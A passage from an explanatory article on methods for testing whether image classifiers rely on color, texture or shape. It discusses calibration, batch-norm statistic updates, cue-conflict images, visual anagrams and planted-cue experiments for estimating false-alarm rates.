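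Their correction, MCal, starts from pairs of intact and blanked inputs. For each pair, one records the model's answer on the intact input and its list of scores z on the blanked one. One then fits a matrix W and a list of constants b so that the corrected scores

R(z) = Wz + b

favor the answer the model gave on the intact input. The model itself does not change. The fitting problem is convex, meaning that it has no false optimum in which the search could get stuck. The bias grows with the share of the input that is missing, so Sridhar and colleagues fit a separate correction for each share and apply the closest one at test time.

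The researchers tested MCal on medical images, text and tables. It often left less bias than retraining on blanked inputs, and it raised accuracy at every share of missing input. Retraining still worked very well in some cases, leaving a bias of only 0.0007 on brain scans. A single correction for all shares typically did worse than retraining. A full matrix for 1,000 classes has about a million entries and can easily overfit, so the researchers recommend penalizing large values or using a diagonal W, which only rescales each class's own score.

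The same steps should work for grayscale or shuffled images, with different images for fitting and testing. Suppose model B in the invented task computes a score of +1 or −1 from shape, adds 3n, and outputs "positive" when the total is above zero. On grayscale images, where n = 1, the total is 2 or 4, so B always outputs "positive". Subtracting 3 restores its 90% accuracy, which shows that its scores still contain the evidence from shape. If model A's score comes only from color, it is the same for every grayscale image, and no correction can help.

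But if B's quirk replaced its score with a fixed number whenever n is 1, the correction would fail for B too, so a failed correction is not evidence of reliance on color. Recovery can also mislead, because a full matrix can use scores in ways the model didn't, such as treating a high score for "tennis ball" as a sign of a lemon. Fitting only b limits this the most. One advantage of MCal over retraining with labels is that it is meant to reproduce the model's own answers, including its mistakes.

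### Updating the normalization statistics

Many CNNs contain batch normalization layers, which keep the network's internal signals on a common scale. For each channel, the layer subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation σ:

x̂ = (x − μ) / σ.

After training, the layer uses stored values of μ and σ from the training pictures. If a transformation makes a channel's values larger or smaller overall, the stored μ and σ no longer fit, and later layers receive inputs outside their usual range. Someone with access to the weights can measure μ and σ again on transformed pictures, without labels.

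Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, blend the stored mean μ_s with the mean μ_t from n new pictures:

μ̄ = N/(N + n) · μ_s + n/(N + n) · μ_t.

They do the same for the variance. N sets how much weight the stored values keep. With N = 16 and n = 8, the new pictures get one third of the weight.

They tested this on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage to ImageNet pictures. A ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7% with all the available pictures, and to 48.6% with eight at a time. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) independently reports 48.7% with 32 pictures. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also reports better accuracy on unfamiliar data when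 the statistics are updated rather than fixed.

Schneider and colleagues conclude that the features the model relies on are still present in the corrupted pictures, since the weights have not changed. They also argue that shifts in means and variances explain most of the lost accuracy. That seems too strong for this network. Its accuracy was about 76% on clean pictures and 37 points lower on corrupted ones, and updating the means and variances recovered 11.5 of those points, just under a third.

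Their conclusion about features needs a qualification in a test of reliance, because accuracy can recover even if the network relied entirely on color whenever color was available. Suppose a network adds a color signal c and half of a shape signal s, each either +1 or −1, and answers by the sign of c + 0.5s. Its answer always follows color. Suppose also that the color signal is constant in grayscale images, and that normalizing it with the stored statistics gives −2. The network then always answers "negative" and is right half the time. With new statistics, the constant becomes 0, leaving 0.5s, so the network follows shape and reaches 90% accuracy on this invented task.

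Recovery therefore shows that the existing features contain enough other evidence, and that the mismatched statistics had kept the network from using it. This is still more informative than recovery after full retraining, because here the network could not learn new features.

If accuracy doesn't recover, the result is harder to interpret. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because networks get them wrong, the error rate stayed above 99% after the update, and Schneider and colleagues suspect that the learned features are the problem. The update can also fail for technical reasons. Randomly mixing the corruptions removed nearly all of the benefit, because one mean can't fit several kinds of damage. The experimenter should therefore process each transformation separately, with a typical mix of classes in every batch. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*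 (2026) gives 200 as a common batch size for small pictures. Updating the statistics on ordinary pictures is also a useful check, because accuracy on them should hardly change if the batches are large enough.

This method cannot be applied directly to many current models. *Matching High-Dimensional Geometric Quantiles for Test-Time Adaptation of Transformers and Convolutional Networks* (2026) points out that transformers typically use layer or group normalization, which computes its statistics from each picture separately and stores none to replace. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) finds such models more stable under other methods that adapt a model during testing, but those methods change trained parameters and so leave more room for new behavior. The update also does not always help networks that use batch normalization. In the 2020 experiments, it did not help networks pretrained on 3.5 billion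 Instagram pictures, perhaps because corrupted pictures no longer shifted these networks' statistics much.

### Refitting the last layer

Refitting the last layer, as Cai and colleagues proposed, takes little compute even for a very large model, because each picture's features are computed only once, but it requires labels. Some services return a picture's features, often called an embedding, so the test can be run without the model's weights.

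The original last layer may have been trained on different data or by a different method, so a fair comparison uses two new last layers, fitted in the same way. One is fitted to features of ordinary pictures and the other to features of transformed pictures, and both are then tested on transformed pictures that neither was fitted to. If the layer fitted to transformed pictures does much better, the features still separate the classes, but they are arranged differently than for ordinary pictures.

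*On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (Asperti, 2026) fitted simple classifiers to the CLIP features of cropped paintings to tell human work from AI-generated work. With crops 40% as wide as the picture's shorter side, the classifier was right 94.3% of the time. Accuracy fell to 76.3% with 20% crops and to 51.6%, about chance, with 10% crops. The smallest crops may lack the necessary information, or CLIP may fail to extract it from them. Refitting the last layer can't distinguish between these explanations.

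A refitted last layer can learn from the labels to use features that the old one ignored, which new normalization statistics cannot do. If accuracy recovers with new statistics alone, without labels, mismatched signals caused at least part of the drop. If it recovers only with a new last layer, the original model may not have used the features that made the recovery possible.

### Measuring how unfamiliar the pictures are

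Comparing the accuracy drops from the transformation and its control assumes that both are equally unfamiliar to the model, so it would help to measure unfamiliarity directly. One method is to measure how far each altered image lies from its nearest neighbors among ordinary images.

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, November 2026) tested for unfamiliar input in census records rather than images, using the altered records that LIME generates to explain a model's answers. Burger measured each altered record's distance to its 15 nearest neighbors in one set of real records and flagged it if that distance was above a threshold. The threshold was set so that only 10% of a second set of real records exceeded it. The test flagged 10.1% of a third set of real records, close to the expected 10%, and 35.9% of the records that LIME generated.

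The detector missed another kind of change, though. Burger also took real records similar to the one being explained and shuffled each column separately, so one person's age could be paired with another's occupation. The detector flagged only 4.8% of these, fewer than among the independent real records, probably because all the values came from a crowded part of the data. Yet shuffling changed which feature the explanation ranked first in 20.4% of cases, compared with 8.0% when Burger drew a new sample of real records. So a low flag rate does not guarantee that a model will respond to altered inputs as it does to ordinary ones. Nor does a flag prove there is a problem, because an unusual record may still be possible.

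Pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two pictures are, so the usual approach is to measure the distance between their embeddings. The embeddings should come from the model under test if possible, since a picture that is familiar to one model can be unfamiliar to another. The rates for transformed pictures, control pictures and new ordinary pictures should be reported side by side.

Another measure is how far a transformation moves a picture's own embedding. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings and is 1 when they are the same. Asperti compared paintings with their grayscale versions in CLIP and found an average of 0.90 for AI-generated paintings and 0.89 for human ones. Other alterations provide a scale:

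| Alteration | AI-generated paintings | Human paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Grayscale | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Shrunk to 168 pixels and enlarged again | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Shrunk to 112 pixels and enlarged again | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Random crop, 40% of the shorter side | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Shrunk to 24 pixels and enlarged again | 0.63 | 0.56 |

CLIP's normal input here is 336 pixels wide, so removing color changes its representation of a painting about as much as cutting the image's resolution by half or a little more. Asperti concludes that color plays a more limited role in CLIP than one might expect.

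A classifier can fail on grayscale pictures even when the similarity is 0.90, because the direction of the change in the embedding matters as well as its size. Suppose an embedding has two numbers and a classifier uses only the sign of the second. Moving a picture's embedding from (1, 0.1) to (1, −0.1) changes the classifier's answer, although the cosine similarity is 0.98. A much larger increase in the first number would not affect the answer.

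Asperti also used an optimization procedure to shift the embeddings of four AI-generated paintings with almost invisible changes, of at most 5% of the pixel range. The embeddings moved by 0.21 to 0.47 along the two main directions of variation. For comparison, the cosine similarity of 0.90 after removing all color corresponds to a total movement of √(2 − 2 · 0.90), or about 0.45. An almost invisible change can thus move an embedding as far as removing all color does, at least when the change is optimized to do so.

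Embedding distance also mixes the effects of reliance and unfamiliar input, which the experimenter wants to separate. If an embedding represents color, it must change when color is removed, even if grayscale images are familiar to the model.

Distances work best for comparing different strengths of one operation. Schneider and colleagues measured how far each corruption shifted a network's internal means and variances, and used this to predict its accuracy. Predictions within one kind of corruption were off by one or two points, but predictions from one kind to others in the same family, such as from one blur to another, were off by 5 to 15. A control that matches the test transformation in distance may therefore still differ enough in difficulty to account for a modest D. Running two or three different controls better shows how much D depends on the choice of control.

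## Cross-checking with images that still look familiar

An experimenter can avoid some of the strangeness of gray or shuffled pictures by changing a property instead of removing it, for example by giving a cat an elephant's skin or making an eggplant yellow. These pictures still contain color, texture and shape, so a model is less likely to fail merely because one of them is missing. The wrong answers also help show why the model failed. If it labels the cat an elephant, the skin probably influenced the answer, whereas a label unrelated to either animal, such as "oven", may only be a response to unfamiliar input.

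### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues made their cue-conflict images from the 160 object photographs they had used for the silhouettes and 48 pictures of textures, three for each of the 16 categories. The animal textures were mostly patches of skin or fur. Bottles have no characteristic surface, so their textures were photographs of many bottles side by side. All four networks labeled both the object photographs and the texture pictures correctly. The researchers used style transfer to give each object the surface of a texture picture, making five images for each of the 256 pairings of shape and texture categories. They left the 80 images with matching shape and texture out of the analysis.

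If nₛ answers match the shape and nₜ match the texture, then

shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ).

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

A general breakdown on unfamiliar images, which the silhouette test couldn't rule out, can't produce a result like this. A network that guessed at random would match the shape and the texture equally often, for a shape bias of 50%, whereas ResNet-50 gave about 3.5 texture answers for every shape answer. Unfamiliarity can still matter if it affects one cue more than the other. Style transfer often distorts outlines, and a network that can't make out the shape may rely on the texture instead.

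The researchers gave the volunteers neutral instructions and told them there was no right answer. When they asked other volunteers to ignore texture, the results hardly changed, and volunteers asked to ignore shape still showed a substantial shape bias. However, the answer buttons had icons, and Burgert and colleagues point out that icons mostly show outlines, which may have nudged unsure volunteers toward shape.

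### Changing the test images but not the network

Burgert and colleagues also object that style transfer covers the background with texture, so texture fills the whole picture while the shape occupies only part of it. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, had already measured how much this matters. They tested a standard ResNet-50 on the original cue-conflict images, then on versions with a white background, and then on versions with both a white background and a smaller object. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

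| Test images | Shape bias | Answers matching either cue | Matching shape | Matching texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 65.8% | 14% | 52% |
| White background | 66.3% | 66.3% | 44% | 22% |
| White background, half size | 87.7% | 57.1% | 50% | 7% |
| White background, quarter size | 89.1% | 42.7% | 38% | 5% |

The same network went from mostly texture answers to mostly shape answers without retraining, so shape bias depends on the pictures as well as the network. The change isn't due only to the smaller area of texture, because the white background also makes the outline stand out.

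The last two rows show another problem. Shrinking the object from half to quarter size raised shape bias slightly, even though the network recognized fewer shapes. The ratio rose because texture answers fell even faster.

### The critique by Kim and colleagues

Kim and colleagues make this problem with ratios one of their three main criticisms. A network that outputs the shape's class for 8% of images and the texture's class for 2% has the same shape bias as one that does so for 80% and 20%, although the second network recognizes each cue ten times as often.

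Their first criticism is that style transfer, besides letting pieces of the texture picture's shapes leak through, can let one cue hide the other, as when a keyboard vanishes under elephant skin. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both cues, and the participants got the shape right 78% of the time but the texture only 42% of the time. If people can't tell what a texture is, a network's failure to name it is weak evidence that the network ignores texture.

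The other criticism is that restricting the labels can change the recorded answer. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", but only "cat" and "dog" are allowed, the test records "cat". On average, CNNs trained on ImageNet named the shape in 20% of the images and the texture in 30% with restricted labels, but only 4% and 21% when all labels were allowed.

The restriction seems to inflate accuracy more than it distorts the ratio. For the 14 CNNs that Kim and colleagues list individually, the average shape bias is about 20% with restricted labels and 17% without. (It is hard to see how the averages of 20% and 30% fit with this, since they would imply a shape bias of about 40%.)

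Their replacement benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 pictures, each showing only one cue. The shape pictures are white outlines on black of objects with distinctive forms, such as clocks and hourglasses. The texture pictures are rearranged patches from inside objects with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberries and brain coral. The same CNNs recognized 46% of the shape pictures and 63% of the texture pictures over all labels.

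Kim and colleagues score each cue by the rank r that the network gives the correct label, averaged over N pictures:

sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1/rᵢ.

First place counts as 1, second place as 1/2 and hundredth place as 1/100, so a near miss gets partial credit. An ordinary ResNet-50 was almost balanced, scoring 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture. Separate scores are useful for interpreting a ResNet-50 trained against strong adversarial attacks. Its shape bias on the old images was 74%, compared with 22% for the ordinary network. On the new pictures, however, it scored lower on both cues, with 0.43 for shape and 0.50 for texture, so by this measure it had not become better at recognizing shapes.

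However, REFINED-BIAS no longer puts the two cues in conflict. Each picture lacks one of them, so the benchmark is a pair of removal tests, and white lines on black look nothing like photographs. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this concern and argue that the higher accuracy suggests a milder shift from the training pictures. That is plausible, but they also chose categories that are easy to recognize from one cue, which would raise accuracy by itself. Because the two halves use different categories, the benchmark also can't show whether a network uses texture to recognize a clock.

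### Preference and reliance

A network that always follows texture when texture and shape conflict may still rely on shape in ordinary photographs. Suppose a network follows texture when the texture is clear and shape otherwise, and the texture is clear in 60% of ordinary photographs. Every texture in a conflict test comes from a picture that networks recognize easily, so this network follows texture every time. Its shape bias is zero, even though it relies on shape in 40% of ordinary photographs.

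Burgert and colleagues distinguish salience from reliance. When cues in a test image conflict, a classifier can follow one because it is prominent in that image, even if another is more useful in ordinary pictures.

But a conflict can also expose reliance that a removal test misses. Suppose texture t and shape s are each +1 or −1 and always agree in ordinary pictures, and a network classifies pictures by the sign of 2t + s. Removing the texture sets t to 0, and the network still classifies every picture correctly from s. Reversing only the texture changes the total for a positive picture from 3 to −1, so the classification flips. The network relies on texture, but accuracy doesn't fall when texture is removed because shape carries the same information.

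### Fruit in unusual colors

Natural variation is a way to change a property without style transfer. In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a CLIP model on 37 kinds of fruit and vegetables. They paired each name with nine colors to make 333 phrases, such as "green apple" and "purple lemon", then collected 20 web pictures for each phrase and removed irrelevant ones by hand. CLIP correctly classified 81.02% of the standard test pictures and 51.25% of the color variants.

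The two sets of pictures that Gare and colleagues compare differ in more than color, although they attribute the whole drop in accuracy to color. The color variants come from a different source and include sketches, drawings and artificially colored photographs. CLIP may misclassify a drawing of a purple lemon because it is a drawing. Even a realistic photograph of a purple lemon is unfamiliar, because lemons are rarely purple.

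The researchers combined every name with every color, so their phrases must include ordinary combinations such as "yellow lemon". The pictures for those phrases are a useful control, because comparing them with the purple lemons would keep the source the same and make the mix of styles more similar. If CLIP were right on 70% of the ordinarily colored web pictures, about 11 of the 30 points would come from the change of source and style, and color could account for at most the other 19 or so.

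The wrong answers are better evidence of reliance on color than the size of the accuracy drop. Gare and colleagues report that CLIP often chose a class that matched the color, with predictions for a yellow eggplant shifting toward "lemon". Unfamiliarity alone doesn't obviously explain why the errors would match the color. The researchers don't give a rate for these errors. One could count how many wrong answers for yellow eggplants are yellow fruits, then compare that with the same count for purple eggplants.

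Two other studies use better-matched pictures. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) starts from 220 black-and-white pictures of objects and fills in the same outlines with typical or atypical colors, so the style stays constant. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) edits pictures with an image generator, for example to change an animal's color, and has the same generator redraw the ordinary pictures so that both versions carry whatever traces it leaves. The editing doesn't always work. The researchers accepted 88.9% of the color edits but only 36.4% of the edits that changed the number of objects.

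A blue strawberry is still unusual even when the style of the image is familiar. Testing with fruits that naturally come in several colors avoids this problem, since a model has probably seen many red and green apples. But training on both also makes color less useful for recognizing apples, so a model that ignores color for apples may still rely on it for strawberries.

### The same squares in two arrangements

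Patch shuffle scrambles a recognizable picture. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) found a way to rearrange squares so that both arrangements show something recognizable. The two images in each of their 72 pairs are made of the same 16 squares. In one pair, the squares form a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other.

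They made the pairs with a diffusion model, which produces a picture by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, the model computed one correction that would make the current arrangement look more like a wolf and another that would make the rearranged squares look more like an elephant. The program put the second correction back into the first arrangement and combined the two, so that the finished picture would look like a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

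There are nine animal categories, and a pair counts as correct only if the network labels both pictures correctly. Random guessing would get 1 pair in 81 right, or 1.2%. A network that used only which squares were present, and not where they were, would give both pictures the same label and score zero, so a high score requires information about the arrangement.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Both pictures correct |
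|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 41.4% | 2.8% |
| BagNet-33 | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ViT-B/16, trained with labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained with captions | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |

A ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. The two ViT-B/16 networks are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but one solves more than three times as many anagrams as the other.

Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. The pictures look like black paint on a gray background, and a network may fail because it has seen few such paintings. Networks that learned from web captions have probably seen many more paintings than ImageNet networks have, so familiarity could explain part of the gap between the two groups. Testing the same networks on ordinary generated paintings in this style, with no anagram, would show how much. The score also exaggerates differences in accuracy.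 If a network gets each picture right independently with probability p, it gets both right with probability p², so 41% accuracy on single pictures becomes 17% on pairs and 88% becomes 77%.

Doshi and colleagues use the BagNets to check that networks can't solve the anagrams from small details where squares meet. The BagNets' near-chance scores support this, but the control is weaker than it looks because BagNets also did extremely badly on stylized pictures. They might fail on these painted anagrams even if those details were informative.

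Comparing internal features gives better evidence because it keeps the painting style constant. Doshi and colleagues compared three kinds of picture pairs: those with the same squares but different animals, those with the same animal but different squares, and those with neither in common. In the last layers of EVA-CLIP, which also learned from captions, showing the same animal made two pictures' features more similar, but sharing squares no longer did. In ResNet-50, pictures with the same squares remained the most similar at every layer. An unfamiliar style affects all three kinds of pairs, so it doesn't readily explain this pattern.

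The anagram score also differs from shape bias, with a correlation of 0.64 between them across 86 networks. Training on stylized pictures raised shape bias substantially but hardly changed the anagram score. This suggests that some of the apparent gain in shape use came from relying less on texture, rather than from making better use of how parts are arranged.

### Models with a planted cue

All these tests are hard to validate because nobody knows which cues a network trained on ordinary photographs really uses. For example, Kim and colleagues validated their benchmark by checking that it gave higher shape preference for training methods they expected to promote shape, but this check is only sound if their expectation is correct. A more direct check is to add an artificial cue to the training pictures, control how well it predicts the label, and see whether a test detects it.

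Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with CIFAR-10 in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They laid one of ten artificial textures over each photograph and varied the probability p that the texture matched the object's class. At p = 0.10, the texture gives no information about the class, because a texture chosen at random would match one time in ten. At p = 1, it identifies the class perfectly. For each value of p, the researchers fitted a new last layer to each of seven fixed representations of the images, from raw pixels to CLIP features.

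They tested these classifiers in four conditions. In matched pictures, texture and object go together as often as in training. In conflict pictures, they belong to different classes. Texture-suppressed pictures lack the overlay, and object-suppressed pictures combine 90% texture with 10% of a badly degraded photograph. These are the averages, and the last column subtracts texture-suppressed accuracy from matched accuracy:

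| p | Accuracy, matched | Accuracy, conflict | Follows texture, conflict | Accuracy, texture suppressed | Follows texture, object suppressed | Drop without texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% | 65.9% | 10.7% | −8.0 points |
| 0.25 | 72.0% | 55.2% | 9.9% | 66.1% | 23.9% | 5.9 points |
| 0.50 | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% | 65.7% | 35.8% | 18.3 points |
| 0.75 | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% | 62.7% | 48.0% | 28.6 points |
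| 1.00 | 100.0% | 11.4% | 85.5% | 35.6% | 83.7% | 64.4 points |

The classifiers in the first row had no reason to use the texture, and the conflict test confirms that they didn't. They were wrong on 43.1% of the conflict pictures. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, 4.8% of all answers would match the texture by chance, and 4.9% did. At p = 1, the same calculation predicts 9.8%, but 85.5% of the answers matched the texture.

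The classifiers in the first row were right on 65.9% of the pictures without an overlay and 56.9% of those with a conflicting one. Accuracy fell because the overlay obscured the objects, but someone who saw only this nine-point drop could conclude that the conflicting texture had misled the classifiers. When Park and colleagues obscured the objects more by raising the overlay's weight from 0.15 to 0.50, conflict accuracy at p = 0.10 fell from 70.4% to 52.0%, but the share of answers that followed the texture rose only from 3.3% to 5.6%.

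### Checking that the model learned the cue

Planting a cue doesn't guarantee that a network will use it. Wolff and Wolff studied this in 2022 with simple pictures that combined colored circles, shapes and textured patches. Their networks relied more on whichever feature covered more pixels. They relied less on a feature if its appearance varied or if it was missing from some training pictures. When the features were about equal in size, the networks had no clear bias toward color, shape or texture.

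A network can rely on a small cue even when larger ones are available. Wolff and Wolff reproduced an earlier experiment in which each handwritten digit came with a single extra pixel whose position gave away the answer. In the original experiment, removing the pixel cut accuracy from 100% to 13%. But when Wolff and Wolff trained a network on digits that all looked much alike, it learned to use the digits instead. An experimenter therefore needs to confirm that each model learned the intended cue, using a test other than the removal test being evaluated.

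As a simple check, *Hide and Seek* (2026) plants a colored block in 0% to 100% of the training pictures, then compares accuracy on clean pictures with accuracy on pictures that contain the block at the same rate as the training set. The gap indicates how much the classifier depends on the block. *HullProbe* (2026), a study of ship classifiers, includes a watermark too small for the network to learn. Its measure of reliance on the watermark is correctly near zero, even though the watermark was present during training.

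*HullProbe* also measures how often a correct answer changes when only the color of a ship's hull changes, which is close to the definition of reliance. Across 35 combinations of training method and planted color cue, this rate correlated at −0.97 with accuracy on the group of pictures where the model did worst. Methods designed to reduce use of the planted cue thus lowered the rate and raised that accuracy.

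Later training can undo the planting, so the check should come after the last training step. Park and colleagues also trained whole networks on random textures, and only 6.8% of the networks' conflict answers then followed the texture. After one more pass through pictures with highly predictive textures, 82.7% did.

### Estimating the false-alarm rate

With such models, an experimenter can measure how often a removal test wrongly reports reliance:

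1. Train a group of networks in which the planted property varies independently of the label (non-users) and a group in which it predicts the label (users). Use the same architecture and several random starts for both.
2. Confirm with a conflict test that the non-users ignore the property and the users follow it.
3. Apply the removal test to every network, and report reliance whenever the drop exceeds a threshold fixed in advance.
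4. Divide the number of non-users that the test flags by the number of non-users. This is the false-alarm rate, F. The same fraction for the users is the detection rate, H.

One could evaluate a grayscale test by training classifiers on gray photographs that have been tinted. Some classifiers would see random tints, so they would have no reason to use color, while others would see a different tint for each class and could learn to rely on it. Gray pictures would then be unfamiliar to both groups, but only the second group would lose a cue. Adding tints to color photographs would not work as well, because the first group could still rely on the natural colors.

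Park and colleagues' averages show why the cross-check must use the removal operation under evaluation. Removing their overlay leaves a cleaner photograph, so the non-users gained eight points on average and few of them would trigger a false alarm. Suppose their individual drops follow a bell curve around −8 points with a standard deviation of 6. With a threshold of 5 points, the test would flag about 1.5% of them. If the operation also made the pictures strange enough that accuracy fell by 10 points, the average drop would be 2 points, and the same threshold would flag about 31%. The spread is invented, since the published averages don't give it, but fragility does raise the false-alarm rate.

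Loosening the threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms, as *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) reports for classifiers that use both pictures and text. At a strict threshold, its method caught 73.8% of the cases driven by a planted text cue, with no false alarms. A looser threshold caught 81.0%, with false-alarm rates of 4.4% and 6.7% on the two collections.

Small groups give only rough rates. If none of 20 non-users triggers the test, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). A rate measured for one kind of cue may also be wrong for another. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examined training methods meant to reduce the use of planted cues. Its diagnostic showed clearer changes for patches and backgrounds, which are easy to separate from the object, than for color. Natural cues are even harder to separate, so F is probably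 best treated as a lower estimate when the planted cue is easy to isolate.

F is the chance that the test flags a non-user, not the chance that a flagged network is a non-user. The second depends on how common reliance is. If a share π of the tested networks really use the property, the share of positive reports that are wrong is

F(1 − π) / [F(1 − π) + Hπ].

With F = 0.2 and H = 0.9, 18% of positive reports are wrong if half of the networks use the property, and 47% are wrong if only a fifth do.
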